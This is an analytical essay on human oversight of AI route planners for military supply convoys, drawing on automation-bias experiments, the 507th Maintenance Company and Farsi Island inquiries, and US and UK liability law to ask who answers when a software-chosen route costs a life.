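General familiarity with technology may not help much. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that a little knowledge brings overconfidence, much as psychologists report for beginners in other fields. In Frame and colleagues' truck experiment, people who called themselves familiar with algorithms or route planning trusted the advisers more and did worse.

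Officers probably need specific practice at finding faults. If 1% of a good planner's routes are faulty and an officer approves 30 routes a night, she will see a faulty one about every three nights. She will be right to approve all the others. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. Officers could therefore find it harder to catch the remaining errors as a planner improves.

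Units can test human oversight by planting faulty routes in exercises, such as one over a destroyed bridge, and counting how many the approving officers stop. If they stop 24 out of 40, their catch rate is about 60%, give or take 15 percentage points. That measurement is a far better basis for relying on human approval than a rule that someone must approve each route. Units have to keep the planted routes out of live operations, where a driver could follow one that the officers missed.

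### The case for advising tired planners

None of these experiments shows that staffs would do better without software. On one of Layton and colleagues' flights, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes flew south around a storm into a headwind, which took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. Nineteen of the 20 pilots who had the computer's help took the faster northern route. On the Texas flight, one pilot without that help went all the way around the storm and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route required.

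These pilots averaged 9,300 hours of airline flying and were not under fire. A staff officer planning her twentieth convoy at the end of a long shift will probably miss more than they did. Software does not get tired, so it can compare every road on the map as thoroughly at four in the morning as at noon.

Good software with even weak human review can therefore produce better routes than a tired human planner. Suppose officers working alone choose a poor route 20% of the time and the software does so 5% of the time. An officer reviews the software's routes, rejecting half of the poor ones and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones. She replaces each rejected route with her own, which is poor 20% of the time. About 4% of the final routes are poor, compared with 20% when officers work without software.

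If she stops only one poor route in ten, the result is about 5.6%. Her review then does more harm than good, because she replaces too many good routes with bad ones of her own. With these figures, she has to stop about a quarter of the poor routes for her review to be worthwhile.

The case depends on the software making fewer bad choices than the staff, which nobody has shown for convoys under attack. The software's errors may also do more harm than the same number of staff errors, because tired officers tend to make different mistakes, while software with the wrong drone range will repeat the same mistake for every convoy until somebody corrects it.

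### Pressure to cut staff and time

The staff who gain most from software are also the ones least able to check it, and success may leave them with even less time. This is one of six main risks that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list for military decision support:

- People hand over so much of the thinking that their own critical thinking suffers.
- They rely too heavily on the software's answers, which is automation bias.
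- Leaders see how quickly the software works and cut the people and time available for judgement.
- Staff stop cross-checking information because they assume the software has already done it.
- The training data does not match the operation, or the incoming data is poor or deliberately corrupted.
- The AI itself fails, often without any warning, and may report high confidence in a wrong answer.

The pressure to cut staff is especially hard to resist because needing fewer people is a main reason for buying the software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves hold up as a model the XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003, and they look for improvements of the same size elsewhere.

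Cutting staff and planning faster both reduce the time officers have to review each route. Ten officers with two hours to review 60 routes can spend 20 minutes on each. If the headquarters keeps only two of those officers, they can spend four minutes, and if faster planning then doubles the number of routes, they can spend two. If the five checks take three minutes per route, the officers can no longer complete them all, even though a person still approves every route. Investigators might later blame the approving officer for missing a fault she didn't have time to find.

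A commander can protect the quality of review by limiting how many routes one officer may approve in an hour. Officers can also spend more time on the routes that need it. If they have 60 routes to review and an average of four minutes for each, they could spend one minute on each of the 45 that have fresh data and a clear advantage over the alternatives, and 13 minutes on each of the other 15. This sorting would miss routes that look safe because of an error in the data, so officers should also pick a few of the 45 at random and examine them more closely.

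Deep staff cuts also remove the people who could plan routes by hand if the software failed. A headquarters that loses its server will need them immediately and won't have time to train replacements.

### Approving each route or approving limits

Having an officer approve every route works only if the truck can contact the officer when its route has to change. If the driver reaches the river and finds the bridge down, delivering the shells by way of the village takes 135 minutes in total. Waiting 20 minutes for approval raises that to 155 minutes and leaves the truck parked at an obvious target.

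The officer can instead approve limits within which the software chooses the route. The officer sets the roads the truck may use, the latest arrival time, the highest total risk and how old the data may be. Within those limits, the software can change the route without further approval.

| Situation | Officer approves each route | Officer approves limits |
|---|---|---|
| Before departure | She checks the route and its turn-back points | She checks the limits and the order to follow if no route meets them |
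| Bridge down, link working | The truck waits for a new approval | The software reroutes and reports the change |
| Bridge down, link lost | The driver or robot follows an instruction approved in advance | The software reroutes using the data it carries, or follows the fallback order |

When communications fail, the two methods are more alike than they sound, because a staff that approves each route still has to decide beforehand whether a cut-off truck should return, halt or switch to a named alternative. If it doesn't, a driver has to choose without authority, and a robot will follow the default its programmer set.

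Approving limits requires more equipment on the vehicle, which has to carry its own map, threat data and route planner because it cannot consult the server. It also requires more careful wording, because the officer has to specify what the vehicle should do if no route meets the limits. If the officer had required arrival within 90 minutes, no route from the broken bridge would have qualified, and software without a fallback order would have left the truck at the riverbank.

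A cap on risk can fail if the software applies it only to the part of the journey still ahead. Suppose the cap is 3%. A truck completes a stretch with a 2% risk and changes route, and the new route is again allowed a risk of up to 3%. If this happens three times, the risk over the whole journey can reach nearly 9%, even though each new route was within the cap. The software should count the risk from the start of the journey and request approval when the total reaches the limit. If the link is down at that point, the fallback order applies.

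Limits are also harder to use when other units are operating nearby. A vehicle that has lost its communications link cannot receive news that another convoy has taken the village road, or that engineers have just mined it. The officer can reserve certain roads for each convoy and set the permission to reroute to expire after a few hours. If the vehicle has also lost satellite positioning, it may be unable to determine whether it is still inside the approved area. It should then compare its estimated position error with the width of that area and stop rerouting when the error is larger.

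An earlier US Army Research Laboratory experiment varied how much of the convoy's routing RoboLeader handled by itself. Wright and colleagues found that more autonomy did not always improve participants' performance or awareness of their surroundings, and in some cases performance fell at the highest level of autonomy. Supervisors may need regular updates on where the convoy is and why it turned, even when their approval isn't needed.

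Letting the software change the route within set limits suits cargo robots best, because their communication links often fail and a bad route change risks a machine rather than a crew. For a crewed truck, the officer could let the software propose changes within those limits and leave the decision to the driver, who can see, for example, whether a bridge is still standing.

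## Deciding who is responsible when a route costs lives

No widely reported inquiry has attributed deaths to a route that AI chose. This is weak evidence that no such deaths have occurred, because armies keep route records secret and would probably attribute a truck lost in an ambush to enemy action. Older inquiries into wrong turns are the best available guide to what investigators would look for.

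### How the 507th Maintenance Company entered Nasiriyah

On 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, 33 American soldiers in 18 vehicles drove by mistake into Nasiriyah, where Iraqi forces attacked them. The U.S. Army's *Attack on the 507th Maintenance Company* reconstructs the journey. The 507th, which maintained equipment for a Patriot missile battalion, was last in a column of 600 vehicles.

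The company was to follow a route called Blue, switch to Jackson, which passed southwest of the city, and later rejoin Blue. Soldiers at a traffic control point were to direct the company onto Jackson. The commander, Capt. Troy King, had received the orders and maps on a CD-ROM, but he highlighted only Blue on his map and believed it was his assigned route. He relied mainly on that map and on a commercial GPS receiver with an arrow showing which way to go and how far.

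Soft sand and breakdowns then split the company. The slower group took 22 hours to cover an 80-kilometre leg, and King waited for it while the main convoy went ahead. To catch up, he took the most direct route to the highway. It was only about 15 kilometres, but the rough ground made it a five-hour drive.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 14:00 | The main convoy leaves |
| 19:30 | King follows with the delayed vehicles |
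| 23 March, about 01:00 | They reach the turn onto Jackson, find no working control point, and stay on Blue |
| About 05:30 | King sees lights ahead, takes them for an industrial site and continues |
| About 06:00 | They miss a left turn, leave Blue and head into the city |
| About 07:00 | On their way back through the city, they come under fire |

King realised he was off the route only after driving out of the city's north side. His GPS receiver showed that the route was due west, but he saw no paved road in that direction, so he turned the convoy round. He missed the turn south while under fire, and the convoy went almost three kilometres farther before it had room for another U-turn.

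Eleven soldiers died, seven were captured and 16 got out. That adds up to 34, one more than the convoy carried, apparently because a soldier who died in captivity was counted twice.

The Army attributed the navigation error to the pace of the advance, acute fatigue, isolation and the harsh conditions. It also said two safeguards could have reduced the risk. One was a brief-back rehearsal, in which a leader explains the plan back to the staff who issued it. Nobody held one, but if they had, King would probably have described the wrong route to the staff. The other was the control point, which was no longer operating when the company arrived.

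Nothing in the Army's account suggests that the GPS receiver was faulty. Its arrow pointed towards a waypoint west of the city, roughly the direction of both the right road and the wrong one. A tired driver can therefore misunderstand the route even when the display gives the correct direction.

The review team described decisions but left the chain of command to assess them. AP's *Ambushed Army Unit was Waved in Wrong Direction* reported a Texas congressman's account that American soldiers at a checkpoint had sent the company the wrong way. According to the Army, which relied on King's own statement, soldiers at the junction only confirmed that Route Blue continued north. They may have answered his question correctly without knowing that he should have been on Route Jackson. In *What Happened to the 507th Maintenance Company*, a student paper at the Army's academy for senior sergeants, Singer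 (2008) blamed poor training and incompetent senior leaders.

The conversation at the junction matters because the congressman's version puts much of the fault on the soldiers there, while King's own version leaves most of it with King. A recording could have settled what was said.

### Two boats off Farsi Island

On 12 January 2016, two US Navy riverine boats left Kuwait for Bahrain, a trip of 259 nautical miles. They strayed from the planned course, and one had engine trouble. Iranian forces seized both boats and their ten sailors near Farsi Island and released them the next morning.

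The crews of two U.S. boats seized by Iran had made a navigation error, according to USNI News' *U.S. Boat Crew Navigation Error, Not Technology Tampering, Led to Seizure* (2016), although many people had suspected that Iran spoofed the boats' navigation. KERO's *Sailors captured by Iran were ill-prepared* reported that both crews had seen an island and checked their displays, which showed it as a small purple dot. Enlarging the dot would have shown the name of a well-known Iranian base. The crews had paper charts on board but did not use them, and nobody logged the sighting.

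The U.S. Navy's *Navy Releases Results of Riverine Command Boat, Farsi Island Investigation* (2016) blamed poor leadership and planners who had disregarded risk management standards. PBS's *U.S. sailors ill-prepared for Iran encounter in Gulf, investigation says* (2016) reported that investigators also called the captains and crews derelict, partly for leaving the planned route without approval. Six officers and three enlisted sailors had received or faced disciplinary action.

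Although nobody had died, the Navy judged individuals, which the Army's report on Nasiriyah had declined to do. ProPublica's *Trump Keeps Talking About the Last Military Standoff With Iran* reports that two senior commanders in the 5th Fleet also lost their posts, and that the Navy's top ranks disagreed about who was at fault. It also describes overworked crews on constant missions, some of them badly conceived. The Navy, by contrast, said publicly that it had found no significant problem in how the service as a whole trained its units.

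### What investigators would need from a route planner

In both cases, investigators could ask the survivors what they had believed about the route. They can't question software that way, so a headquarters has to save the equivalent information before anything goes wrong.

In the shell delivery example, the bridge route takes 60 minutes with a 2% risk of loss, and the village route takes 75 minutes with a 1% risk. The planner uses the vendor's default risk weight of 10 minutes per percentage point, which nobody in the brigade has changed. Its record of the bridge is eight hours old. Three hours ago, engineers found that the bridge had been destroyed, but their report went into a different system. An officer who can spare only two minutes approves the bridge route. The driver stops at the river and dies when an ambush drone hits the truck.

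| What to save | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Every input, with its source and time | Whether the engineers' report ever reached the planner |
| Software version, including any trained model | Whether investigators are testing the same planner |
| The risk weight and who set it | Whether anyone decided on 10 minutes |
| The alternatives and the screen as it appeared | Whether the officer could see the village route and the age of the bridge record |
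| The approval, its time and the queue behind it | Whether she had time to check |
| Later changes, messages and replies | Whether anyone tried to warn the driver |

The Farsi Island crews' displays could show the information they needed, but only at a higher magnification. Investigators therefore need a record of what was on the screen as well as what was stored in the planner's database. Like the fatigue at Nasiriyah, the queue helps explain the error. A log showing only that the officer approved a bad route would omit the main reason she missed the fault.

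With these records, investigators can run the planner again and change one thing at a time:

| Change | Bridge route | Village route | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 85 | Bridge |
| Mark the bridge as destroyed | Closed | 85 | Village |
| Count each point of risk as 20 minutes | 100 | 95 | Village |

Either change would have sent the truck through the village, so both the stale record and the default weight contributed to the death. The rerun doesn't prove that the driver would have survived on the village road, which had its own 1% risk. It also doesn't show that 20 minutes was the right weight. Somebody has to establish what the commander would have chosen, preferably from a document written before the ambush.

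Investigators should rerun the planner only with information the army had at the time. That includes the engineers' report, but not the ambush drone if nobody had seen it. Adding the drone to the map afterwards would make almost any planner's choice of route look negligent.

Saving the inputs takes little storage. A map of a million cells with ten four-byte values in each takes 40 megabytes, so a headquarters that saved a new copy for each of 60 routes a night would use less than a terabyte a year. Repeating the calculation may be harder. A language model can give two different answers to the same request, and its supplier may have withdrawn the version that the staff used, so the headquarters has to save the answer as well as the inputs.

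The records need protection from damage in an ambush and from tampering by people they might embarrass. Software that reroutes a truck on the move may keep its only log on board, where a fire can destroy it, so the truck should send a copy whenever it has a connection. The unit should also send its records to an office outside its chain of command, which can prevent anyone from editing them after a death.

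### What the law of armed conflict protects

Even with a complete record, the driver's family may have no legal claim. The law of armed conflict mainly limits what each side may do to its enemy, to prisoners and to civilians. It allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers, so the drone crew probably broke no law by killing the driver. It also places no general duty on an army to send its own troops by the safest road.

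Civilians along the road have more protection. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations. In its commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross reads "operations" as including troop movements made with a view to combat. The treaty also requires each side to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. A truck full of shells is a military objective, so parking it beside a crowded market could break this rule.

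The proportionality test, which weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, applies to attacks, and a supply run is not an attack. An army still has a duty of care when it plans a movement, but it has no comparable test for deciding how much delay it must accept to keep a convoy away from a school.

A planner that counts only time, soil and danger to the convoy can steer trucks towards civilians. For example, an open road might take 50 minutes with a 3% risk, while a road through a busy market takes 55 minutes. Enemy drone crews hold their fire near the market, so the reported risk there is only 1%. If each percentage point of risk counts as 10 minutes, the open road scores 80 and the market road 65. The planner picks the market road, which has the lower score, because the civilians there reduce the risk to the convoy.

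The same treaty forbids using the presence of civilians to shield military operations. The planner has no intentions, and staff who don't know why the market road is safer may have no unlawful intent. Once they know, they can't lawfully keep choosing the road for that reason. A hard limit on passing near civilians is safer than a penalty, because a large enough reduction in risk could outweigh a penalty.

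### Command responsibility and military discipline

*Command responsibility* has a narrower meaning in international criminal law than in everyday military speech. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under his effective control. The prosecution must show that he knew or should have known about the crimes and that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them investigated.

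The doctrine therefore applies only when there is an underlying crime. If an officer keeps sending convoys through the market to use the shoppers as a shield, a commander who knows this and does nothing may be criminally liable. The death of the truck driver at the river involves no such crime by the commander's forces, however poor the route. The software's role doesn't change this, because a program cannot be a guilty subordinate.

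In everyday military speech, commanders are responsible for whatever their unit does or fails to do. A navy can remove a commander on this basis without convicting anyone, which is how officers who were not on the boats could be blamed for Farsi Island. This is the form of responsibility most likely to follow from a bad route.

A charge of dereliction of duty is more serious than losing a post but less serious than a war crime charge. American military law punishes service members who neglect a duty they knew or should have known about. The officer in the bridge case would have a weak defense if standing orders told her to replace any bridge report older than four hours. Without such an order, a prosecutor would have more trouble showing what she had failed to do.

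Checklists can have an unfair legal effect. A headquarters that orders its officers to complete every check but gives them too little time creates a duty they cannot perform. A fair inquiry would treat both the officer who skipped a check and the commander who set that pace as possible sources of the failure.

### Suing the army

Domestic law varies much more between countries. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act generally allows people to sue the federal government for negligence, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that service members cannot use it for injuries that arise from their service. The ruling covered three cases, including that of a soldier who died in a barracks fire, so it would also bar claims over an ambush on a supply run.

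Congress made one exception to *Feres* in 2019, allowing service members to claim compensation for malpractice at military hospitals, but it doesn't cover routing decisions. In 2025, the Supreme Court again declined to reconsider *Feres*, with Justice Clarence Thomas dissenting.

Overruling *Feres* might still not help the driver's family, because the Federal Tort Claims Act separately excludes claims arising from combatant activities in wartime and claims arising in a foreign country. The family of a driver killed by bad routing during an exercise in Texas would benefit much more from the end of *Feres* than the family of one killed at a river abroad. American families do receive death benefits without having to prove fault, but these payments don't require anyone to explain the route.

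British law leaves more room to sue over soldiers' deaths. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered claims over soldiers killed in Iraq. Some died when roadside bombs hit their lightly armoured Snatch Land Rovers, and one died when a British tank fired on another. The families argued that the ministry should have provided better vehicles, equipment and training.

The ministry relied partly on combat immunity, the rule that soldiers owe each other no duty of care in the heat of battle. By four votes to three, the court refused to extend this rule to all the planning and buying that comes before a battle, and let the claims go forward. The judges agreed unanimously that the soldiers were still covered by the European Convention on Human Rights while serving abroad. The court did not find that the ministry had been negligent. It warned against claims over high-level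 political decisions or choices made in direct contact with the enemy, but left open claims over decisions that fall between the two.

A vendor's default weight could easily fall in that middle ground. Ministry officials would have accepted it months earlier, with time to ask what it meant. An officer's two-minute approval during a battle looks more like a decision that combat immunity protects. A British claim might therefore succeed more easily against the people who bought and configured the planner than against the officer who approved the route, although no court has tested this.

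Parliament has since limited such claims through the Overseas Operations Act of 2021, which generally stops courts from allowing claims over deaths and injuries in overseas operations after six years, including claims by service personnel. A family that first learns in the eighth year that software chose the route may be too late to sue. Inquests could matter more than lawsuits, and an inquest is perhaps the most likely place for a first public finding about a military route planner. When the body of someone who died violently abroad is brought back to England or Wales, a coroner normally investigates. The coroner can report on how to prevent similar deaths but cannot decide who is liable.

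### Suing the vendor

An American family that cannot sue the Army may try the company that wrote the planner. The company's main protection comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) summarises. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward. The government's contract had required an outward-opening hatch. The Court held that federal law displaces such a claim if three things are true:

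1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers in those specifications.

The protection generally doesn't cover stock models or defects that the specifications didn't address. In *Boyle*, the Court gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. The maker can then satisfy both the contract and a state law that requires a safety feature.

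A route planner's default weight could fall on either side of this line:

| Where the 10-minute weight came from | Would the defence work? |
|---|---|
| The vendor ships it in every copy of a commercial product | Probably not |
| The contract asked for "balanced" routes but gave no figure | Probably not |
| The Army studied and approved the figure, and the vendor warned of its dangers | Probably |
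| The Army ordered 20 minutes and the vendor delivered 10 | No |

The vendor has a reason to get the Army to approve precise settings. This could improve safety if it makes somebody consider them, but it could also produce a long document that an official signs without understanding. The requirement to warn gives some protection against this, since a vendor that knows its default setting gives too little weight to danger to crews has to tell the government.

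*Hencely*, decided in April 2026, limits when contractors can use the defence in a war zone. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, carried out a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, an Army specialist, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when he confronted the bomber. The Army's investigation found Fluor primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise the man. A lower court blocked Hencely's suit, reasoning that Fluor was part of combatant activities under military command. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling six to three because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue.

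By the same reasoning, a company that ran a route planner in a war zone and ignored an order to load engineers' reports could not escape a suit just because the truck it was routing was in combat. The case concerned a contract for services, while *Boyle* concerned equipment. A software company often provides both, selling the planner and updating it every few weeks, so lawyers would argue about whether the fault came from the product or the service.

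*Hencely* lets a claim go ahead, but the family would still have to prove negligence under state law and show that the default weight or missing report caused the death. They would need the planner's records, which the government might refuse to release. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* treats the decision as one about whether federal interests displace state claims, and the decision helps a family only on that question. A vendor that lost would find it hard to recover the money from the government, because the Supreme Court extended *Feres* to block such claims in 1977.

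### Do the rules for autonomous weapons apply?

Most of the American rules cited in debates about military AI do not cover AI that plans routes for supply trucks. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing, legal reviews and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) noted.

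This exclusion covers both software that proposes a route to an officer and an unarmed robot that drives itself along one. If the army mounts a machine gun on the robot, the robot may become a weapon system that needs a legal review, even though its navigation software hasn't changed. Even then, the directive mainly covers whom the robot shoots rather than which route it takes.

The directive may soon be out of date. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* noted in early September that the deadline was approaching, and no new text appears to have become public by early December. The update could extend the weapons directive to decision support, but the order does not require this.

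In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz describe a memorandum that places accountability for AI with the military chain of command instead of outside regulators. That description fits the memorandum's general approach, but its accountability clause only makes commanders answerable for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. The clause does not mention convoy losses, and the memorandum creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

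Another clause, more useful for the bridge case, directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor would presumably need permission to change the risk weight in an overnight update, and the approval would leave a record. The clause would not cover a bad default present from the start.

Bills in Congress also focus on force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A similar record-keeping rule for routes would give investigators most of what they need, but the draft's rule applies to target selection, and it was unclear whether Congress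 would pass the bill.

The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill, would apply to any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates, which is broad enough to include a route planner. But the bill defines the use of force as military force against a target, so its requirements for human control over force would have little effect on software that only chooses routes.

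Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. A route planner fires nothing, so it is hard to call it a weapon, and whether it is a "means or method" is open to argument. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself. Even this definition would leave out a program that only plans the delivery of shells to artillery. A planner's use of civilian traffic as cover would be a better reason for a legal review than how the software is classified.

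General principles for military AI cover more systems than weapons rules do, but they require less. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the weapons directive repeats, cover route planners as well as weapons and require AI to be traceable, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility in the use of AI, according to *The Standard We Have Not Yet Chosen*, an article on the Australian Army site The Cove. The American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, launched in 2023, also covers more than weapons, but it isn't legally binding. An army could document how it built a route planner well enough to satisfy all three without saving the inputs used to plan each route.

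### The responsibility gap

If neither the law nor the rules settle who should answer for the driver's death, perhaps nobody can fairly be blamed for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine harms people but nobody had enough control over it to deserve the blame. He reasoned that people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough. The maker of an ordinary machine controls its design, and the operator controls its use, but a machine that learns may act on rules that neither of them wrote or could foresee.

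In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. He argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. The programmers may have warned about the weapon's limits, and they cannot predict everything it learns. The commander does not control which target it picks. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

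This argument fits a route planner less well than a weapon. The planner kills nobody itself, an officer can reject its route, and the enemy decides to attack. Sparrow was mainly concerned with what an army owes the people it kills. In the bridge case, the army has a different duty, to its own driver. It may legitimately send the driver into danger, but it should not endanger the driver through carelessness.

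The facts of the case also leave little room for a responsibility gap. The planner compared 80 with 85 and returned the lower number, so anyone who knew the bridge record and the risk weight could have worked out the result in advance by hand. Nobody had to understand a neural network to enter the engineers' report or ask what the default meant.

Machine learning could change that. Suppose the 2% risk estimate came from a trained model and the true figure was 8%. The bridge route should have scored 140, and the truck should have gone through the village. Engineers may have been unable to foresee that the model would underestimate the risk at this riverbank, but if it often made the same mistake, a calibration test would probably have exposed it. Someone who fielded the model without such a test could be careless even if they hadn't predicted this error.

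If the army tested the model properly, kept within the tested conditions, and still met an error that no reasonable test would have found, a gap in responsibility remains, because no one would be to blame for the driver's death. Soldiers also die on mines that a competent search missed, and people don't usually conclude that searching for mines is unethical. Matthias might reply that the army chose to depend on a machine it could not fully predict. That is true, and it is a reason to hold the people who made that choice responsible for whether it was sensible.

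Responsibility is harder to assign when several small faults together cause a death. In the bridge case, a clerk left a report in the wrong system, a buyer accepted a default, and an officer approved a route too quickly. None of these faults would normally deserve a serious penalty. Political theorists called this the problem of many hands long before learning machines became a concern, and it describes the case better than the responsibility gap does.

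### Can commanders and institutions answer for it?

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that armies can assign responsibility without finding a single person who controlled everything. A commander can be held responsible for a unit's failure without having caused it, and an institution for the tools it buys. The official American position on weapons is close to this. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes a policy under which commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override the systems they use.

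Tested on the bridge case, this reply works only if the army has decided beforehand who owns each part:

| Part of the case | Who could have changed it | What would make it their fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stale bridge record | The staff who receive engineers' reports | They had the report and a duty to pass it on |
| Default weight | The buyers and the brigade commander | They knew about the setting and never chose a value |
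| Lack of an explanation | The vendor | It knew what the default implied and didn't tell the Army |
| Two-minute review | The commander who set the workload | He knew that the checks took longer |
| Approval | The officer | She had the time and means to get a newer report |
| Ambush | The enemy | Probably nothing, since the driver was a lawful target |

Without this division, each office can blame another. The brigade didn't write the contract, the buyers never saw the bridge report, and the vendor didn't know what cargo the truck would carry. A general who accepts "full responsibility" gives the family someone to be angry with, but may have no power to change the default.

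The reply also depends on the army's willingness to investigate itself, especially where the family cannot sue. Two cases are encouraging. The Navy punished people above the crews after Farsi Island, and Government Executive's *Hard Lessons* (2004) reported that senior Army leaders rushed to reorder their priorities after the 507th's losses at Nasiriyah. But both events were international news, with captured Americans on television. The loss of one truck at a river would put much less pressure on the army to examine its own contracts.

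### Blaming the nearest operator

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned of the opposite danger to a responsibility gap, which she called the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame despite having had little real control, which protects the technology and its designers. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

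The officer who approved the route in the bridge case is an obvious candidate for responsibility, because the log has her name beside the word "approved" and her screen showed the age of the bridge record. The clerk, the buyer and the vendor's programmer are much harder to identify. An inquiry that examined only her decision could blame automation bias and recommend more training without changing the default weight for later trucks.

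Investigators can test whether she deserves the blame by checking how other officers perform in the same role. If officers in the unit's exercises stop only 60% of the planted faulty routes, her mistake comes mostly from the job, and replacing her would achieve little. If they stop 95% with the same workload, her own conduct needs more explanation. Exercises are easier than real night operations, so the comparison probably makes her look somewhat worse than she was.

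Elish's warning doesn't mean that every operator is blameless. The boat crews at Farsi Island had seen land they could not identify, had charts within reach, and could have enlarged the dot in seconds. If a driver had told the officer an hour earlier that the bridge was gone and she approved the route anyway, she would be at fault however badly the vendor had designed the screen.

The nearest operator may also be the driver. He chose to stop at the riverbank, perhaps because he was waiting for instructions or thought the bank gave him some cover. He died and can't explain his decision, so an inquiry may be tempted to treat the halt as the cause of his death. The best evidence in his defence is then the messages headquarters sent him and those it failed to send.
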